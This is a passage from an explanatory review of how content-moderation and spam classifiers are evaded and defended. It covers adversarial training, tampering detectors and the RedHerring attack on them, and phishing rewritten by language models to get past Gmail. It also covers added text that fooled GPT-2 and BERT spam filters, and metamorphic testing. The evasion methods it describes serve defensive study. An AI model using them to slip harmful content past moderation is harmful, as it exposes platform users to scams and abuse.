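To measure the benefit, Marchiori and colleagues calculated how much of an attack's success the training removed, which they call the attack mitigation rate (AMR). With ASR as the attack success rate,

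$$\text{AMR}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{ordinary}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{trained}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

AMR is the percentage by which training reduces an attack's success rate. A drop from 50% to 20% gives an AMR of 60%, and a rise from 4% to 6% gives −50%. The best method created new manipulated images during training and gradually made them stronger. Its AMR reached 96.69% against serious attacks on the bicycle task.

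But adversarial training made the model easier to fool in 20.53% of all comparisons. The table groups these cases by how well the attack had worked on the model without adversarial training.

| Attack success rate on the ordinary model | Share of all failures | Average AMR in those failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 72.53% | −43% |
| 20–40% | 19.77% | −21% |
| 40–60% | 4.77% | −6% |
| 60–80% | 1.50% | −5% |
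| 80–100% | 1.43% | −3% |

Most failures therefore involved attacks that had already rarely worked. An AMR of −43% can mean that an attack's success rate rose from 4% to 5.7%. This change is small for most uses of a classifier, but it could matter to a service that receives millions of such attempts.

Mismatches between the substitute and the target made failure more likely. Of all the failures Marchiori and colleagues recorded, 1.61% occurred when the two matched in all three respects and 28.70% when they differed in all three. But complete matches made up only one in 24 comparisons, and complete mismatches six in 24. Adjusting for this gives failure rates of about 8% and 24%.

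The most useful result for moderation may be that the training method that worked best against strong attacks was less reliable against weak ones. Training on the six simple image changes brought smaller but steadier gains against weak attacks and struggled with strong ones. A service whose users mostly blur pictures or invert their colours might prefer the simpler training. However, the tests used ordinary photographs, and the attackers built their optimised attacks only on substitute models without adversarial training. An attacker who expected the defence could use adversarial training on a substitute too.

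*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves that adversarial training against certain attacks can make a simple linear classifier less robust when there are few training examples, and finds the same effect on real image datasets. This could also be a problem for moderation, where operators have few examples of rare violations and new disguises.

### Detecting altered text

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and adds a second model to judge whether somebody has tampered with the text. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three such models, which all work by changing the text again and measuring how the classifier reacts:

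- WDR removes each word in turn, because removing a word that an attacker planted tends to shift the classifier's scores in a recognisable way.
- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence in its verdict drops by more than 0.05.
- UAPAD adds a small numerical disturbance to the text's vectors and raises an alarm if the verdict changes, because altered texts often lie close to the boundary between two classes.

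All three were 89% to 94% accurate on an equal mix of unaltered news items and items altered by swapping in synonyms, and 56% to 91% accurate on film reviews. Even on news, they raised false alarms for 10% to 20% of unaltered items. At that rate, a platform with a billion messages a day would get at least 100 million false alarms daily, so a tampering alarm could be at most one signal among several.

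Rusert then attacked the alarm itself. The RedHerring program adds words that set off the alarm while the classifier still labels the text correctly. A moderator who reviews the item finds it correctly classified and may start to ignore the alarm. On news items, RedHerring raised FGWS's false alarm rate from 12% to 20% up to 61% to 69%. Averaged over all the datasets, the three models' accuracy on originally unaltered text fell by 39 to 62 percentage points.

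The program had altered the text, so these alarms were partly correct, but Rusert counts them as errors because the alteration did not mislead the classifier. To test the effect on people, Rusert gave three annotators 120 texts with both models' verdicts and asked them to judge whether an attack was under way. They agreed with the alarm's verdict on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts with synonyms meant to fool the classifier, and 41% of RedHerring texts. Their agreement with each other was only fair, and the study didn't follow moderators over time to see whether they lost trust in the alarm.

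One repair is to ignore the detector's alarm when the classifier is very confident, because attacks on the classifier usually leave it unsure. With the cut-off at about 90% confidence, the accuracy of the detector FGWS on RedHerring news items rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share it caught of texts that had actually fooled the classifier fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. A sender could keep altering a message until the classifier was confidently wrong, and the alarm would then be ignored.

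Retraining helped much less. Rusert trained WDR on RedHerring texts and reran the attack on the retrained version. WDR's accuracy on film reviews rose from 3–11% to 12–16%.

RedHerring needs scores from both models, which a platform can keep private. Tampering alarms also work better when they detect something that legitimate senders almost never do, such as using the rare invisible characters in the Microsoft example. Unusual synonyms are a weaker signal because ordinary writers use them often.

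### Language models in place of older classifiers

Senders can also use language models to remove the signs of tampering. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's spam filter on 600 legitimate emails and 600 phishing emails, before and after a language model rewrote the phishing emails. The filter's accuracy fell from 96.83% to 88.00%. That drop understates the damage because half the emails were legitimate and were not rewritten. The published counts imply that missed phishing emails rose from 11 to 117, so recall fell from 98.2% to 80.5%.

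Google announced a month later that it had added a language model of its own. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, writes that Google trained it on phishing, malware and spam, and that it "blocks 20% more spam than before". Wen also says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of such mail. If the 20% applied to the whole service, Gmail would previously have blocked less than 84%, far less than Google had claimed, so the figure must refer to something narrower, such as the work of one component. A more informative figure is that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. That could reflect better filtering, but it also depends on how many scams people sent and how often recipients reported them.

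Language models can also speed up the response to new tricks. According to Wen, the new model reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day as was reviewed before. This could shorten the delay between a report and a new label if the model detects the trick.

Google has since begun using Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's own computer, to check risky websites in the Chrome browser (*How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams*). In October, *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (Moon, 2026) reported plans for similar warnings on phones. A model on the user's computer can respond immediately, even to a scam that nobody has reported. But senders also get a copy they can test against as often as they like. Hong and colleagues measured this danger for models published in smaller versions.

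Spam filters built on newer models can still be fooled by added text. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) used GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, as spam filters and added words or sentences chosen to make spam look legitimate. When the additions came at the very beginning of an email, the filters flagged no spam. The attack grew weaker as the additions moved further down. Unlike a naive Bayes filter, these models take account of word order, so the sender could also exploit the position of the added text.

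Today's models are far more capable than GPT-2, but scattered toxic words, automatic rewriting and disguised text in images got past many models from 2025 and 2026. As with Meta's move from human reviewers to models, a fair comparison would set the old and new detectors to the same false positive rate and let attackers adapt to each. Otherwise the new model may appear more robust only because the available tricks target the old one.

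### Evidence outside the message

If senders can easily rewrite any text, a detector can rely more on things that take time to build, such as an account's history. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) compared text and account features on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One model used 12 measurements of the text in a profile and a sample post, such as the number of links and hashtags. The other used 24 features of the account, including its age, its followers and the digits in its username.

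The study reports each model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human (guessing would give 0.5). In the milder of two tests, Katyal then removed surplus links, hashtags, mentions and capitals from the bots' posts. The harsher test replaced the bots' text measurements with values drawn from human accounts.

| Evidence used | Original text | Posts rewritten | Text measurements replaced |
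|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account only | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

The account model's score could not have changed, because none of its features used the text and the test did not let the bots change their behaviour. The experiment shows that account history was useful evidence on this dataset, but not how well it works against bots that try to imitate human account histories. The 0.466 is close to the expected result when bots and humans have the same distribution of text measurements. Neither test used a language model.

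The dataset also makes account history look more useful than it would be today. It dates from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter (now X) sold verification badges, and 46% of the human accounts were verified, compared with 1% of the bots. Many of the humans were evidently public figures with large followings. An ordinary person who has just joined looks much more like a bot, so a detector that relies on account age would tend to mistake new users for bots.

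Those mistakes would be common at realistic rates of abuse. At its default threshold, the account model missed 11.8% of bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans. If only 1% of accounts were bots, about four in five flagged accounts would belong to people.

Senders can respond by filling in their profiles, buying a badge, or buying or hijacking an old account. Each step takes some money or effort, which is useful in itself. Katyal suggested, but did not test, looking for sudden changes, such as an account that posts about a hobby for six years and then sends coordinated political messages for six weeks.

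### Requiring the same verdict after a harmless change

An operator can look for many weaknesses before senders find them. Engineers take items that the detector classifies correctly, change them in ways that preserve the meaning, such as doubling a letter in a threat, and check that the verdict stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The changed items need no new labels because their meaning is the same.

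Suppose a team has 1,000 prohibited messages that its detector catches and 12 ways of altering them, such as doubling letters or putting full stops inside words. Whenever the team updates the model, it tests all 12,000 altered messages and blocks the release if the detector misses more than 2% of the messages altered in any one way. If a new version misses 1% of the messages with doubled letters but 9% of those with full stops inside words, the engineers know to fix the second problem. At 50 milliseconds per check, the test takes one processor ten minutes.

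The typo tests of RETVec come close to this method. Bursztein and colleagues misspelled an increasing share of the words in the same test texts, in steps of ten percentage points, and measured how quickly each model's accuracy fell. RETVec's accuracy fell more slowly than the other models'. Deleted letters lowered it the most, which a single overall score would not have shown. But average accuracy can also hide changes in individual verdicts. If five items go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

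The test set needs harmless items too. If it contained only prohibited messages, a detector could pass by flagging everything or by treating decorative lettering as a sign of harm. People also have to check that each change preserves the meaning, because a swapped letter can turn one word into another and heavy noise can make a picture unrecognisable.

Such a test could have revealed the weakness of Amazon's classifier to inverted colours, but it only covers changes that someone has thought to include. Engineers can add each new trick to the list as they discover it, which at least prevents a later update from bringing back a weakness they have already fixed.

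### Why a measured gain may not last

A repair can perform well in a test because the attack was designed for the unrepaired system. In the best-known demonstration, from 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a step with no meaningful gradient or by introducing randomness. Image changes that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. The three researchers searched again after replacing the step with a smooth approximation or averaging over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was among the defences that held up.

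Repairs to text and account detectors have mostly been tested against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them, which makes the tests easier. Kulal and colleagues corrected misspellings that DeepWordBug had made without knowledge of the correction step. Marchiori and colleagues built their attacks on models without adversarial training, and Katyal's bots kept the same accounts and behaviour. The attacks on RETVec did target models that used it, and 44.8% of them still succeeded. When Rusert reran RedHerring against the retrained WDR, most of the attack's effect remained. The keyed version of Gmail's file-type model did better, although its attackers had to use substitute models.

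An adaptive test should give the attacker a description of the repair and enough time to work around it. A repair that makes attackers work harder for each successful message can still be worthwhile, even if the attack success rate eventually returns to its old level.

Real senders have months or years to adapt, and mail providers publish little that would show the result. Google has repeated roughly the same figure for years. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* reported that Gmail was stopping about 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or 99.9% of the total, and Wen gave "more than 99.9%" in December 2024. At that volume, a 99.9% rate lets about 15 million messages through each day. If the true rate rose from 99.85% to 99.94%, the number missed would fall by 60%, but both rates would round to 99.9%. In October, Ramírez's (2026) *Gmail bloquea 100 millones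 de intentos de phishing diarios* reported that Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day. That count would rise if the filter improved or if phishers sent more.

An operator could track how much a repair helps by running the old detector in the background on the same traffic and comparing the two each month. But this comparison can mislead once senders adapt to the new detector. They no longer need the tricks that worked on the old one, so the old one may start to look better than it was.

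Published miss rates, estimated from random samples of allowed content, would help more. Meta's prevalence figures come closest, but they don't show how much of the remaining prohibited content was disguised. A rise in evasion could therefore go unnoticed if undisguised violations fell at the same time.
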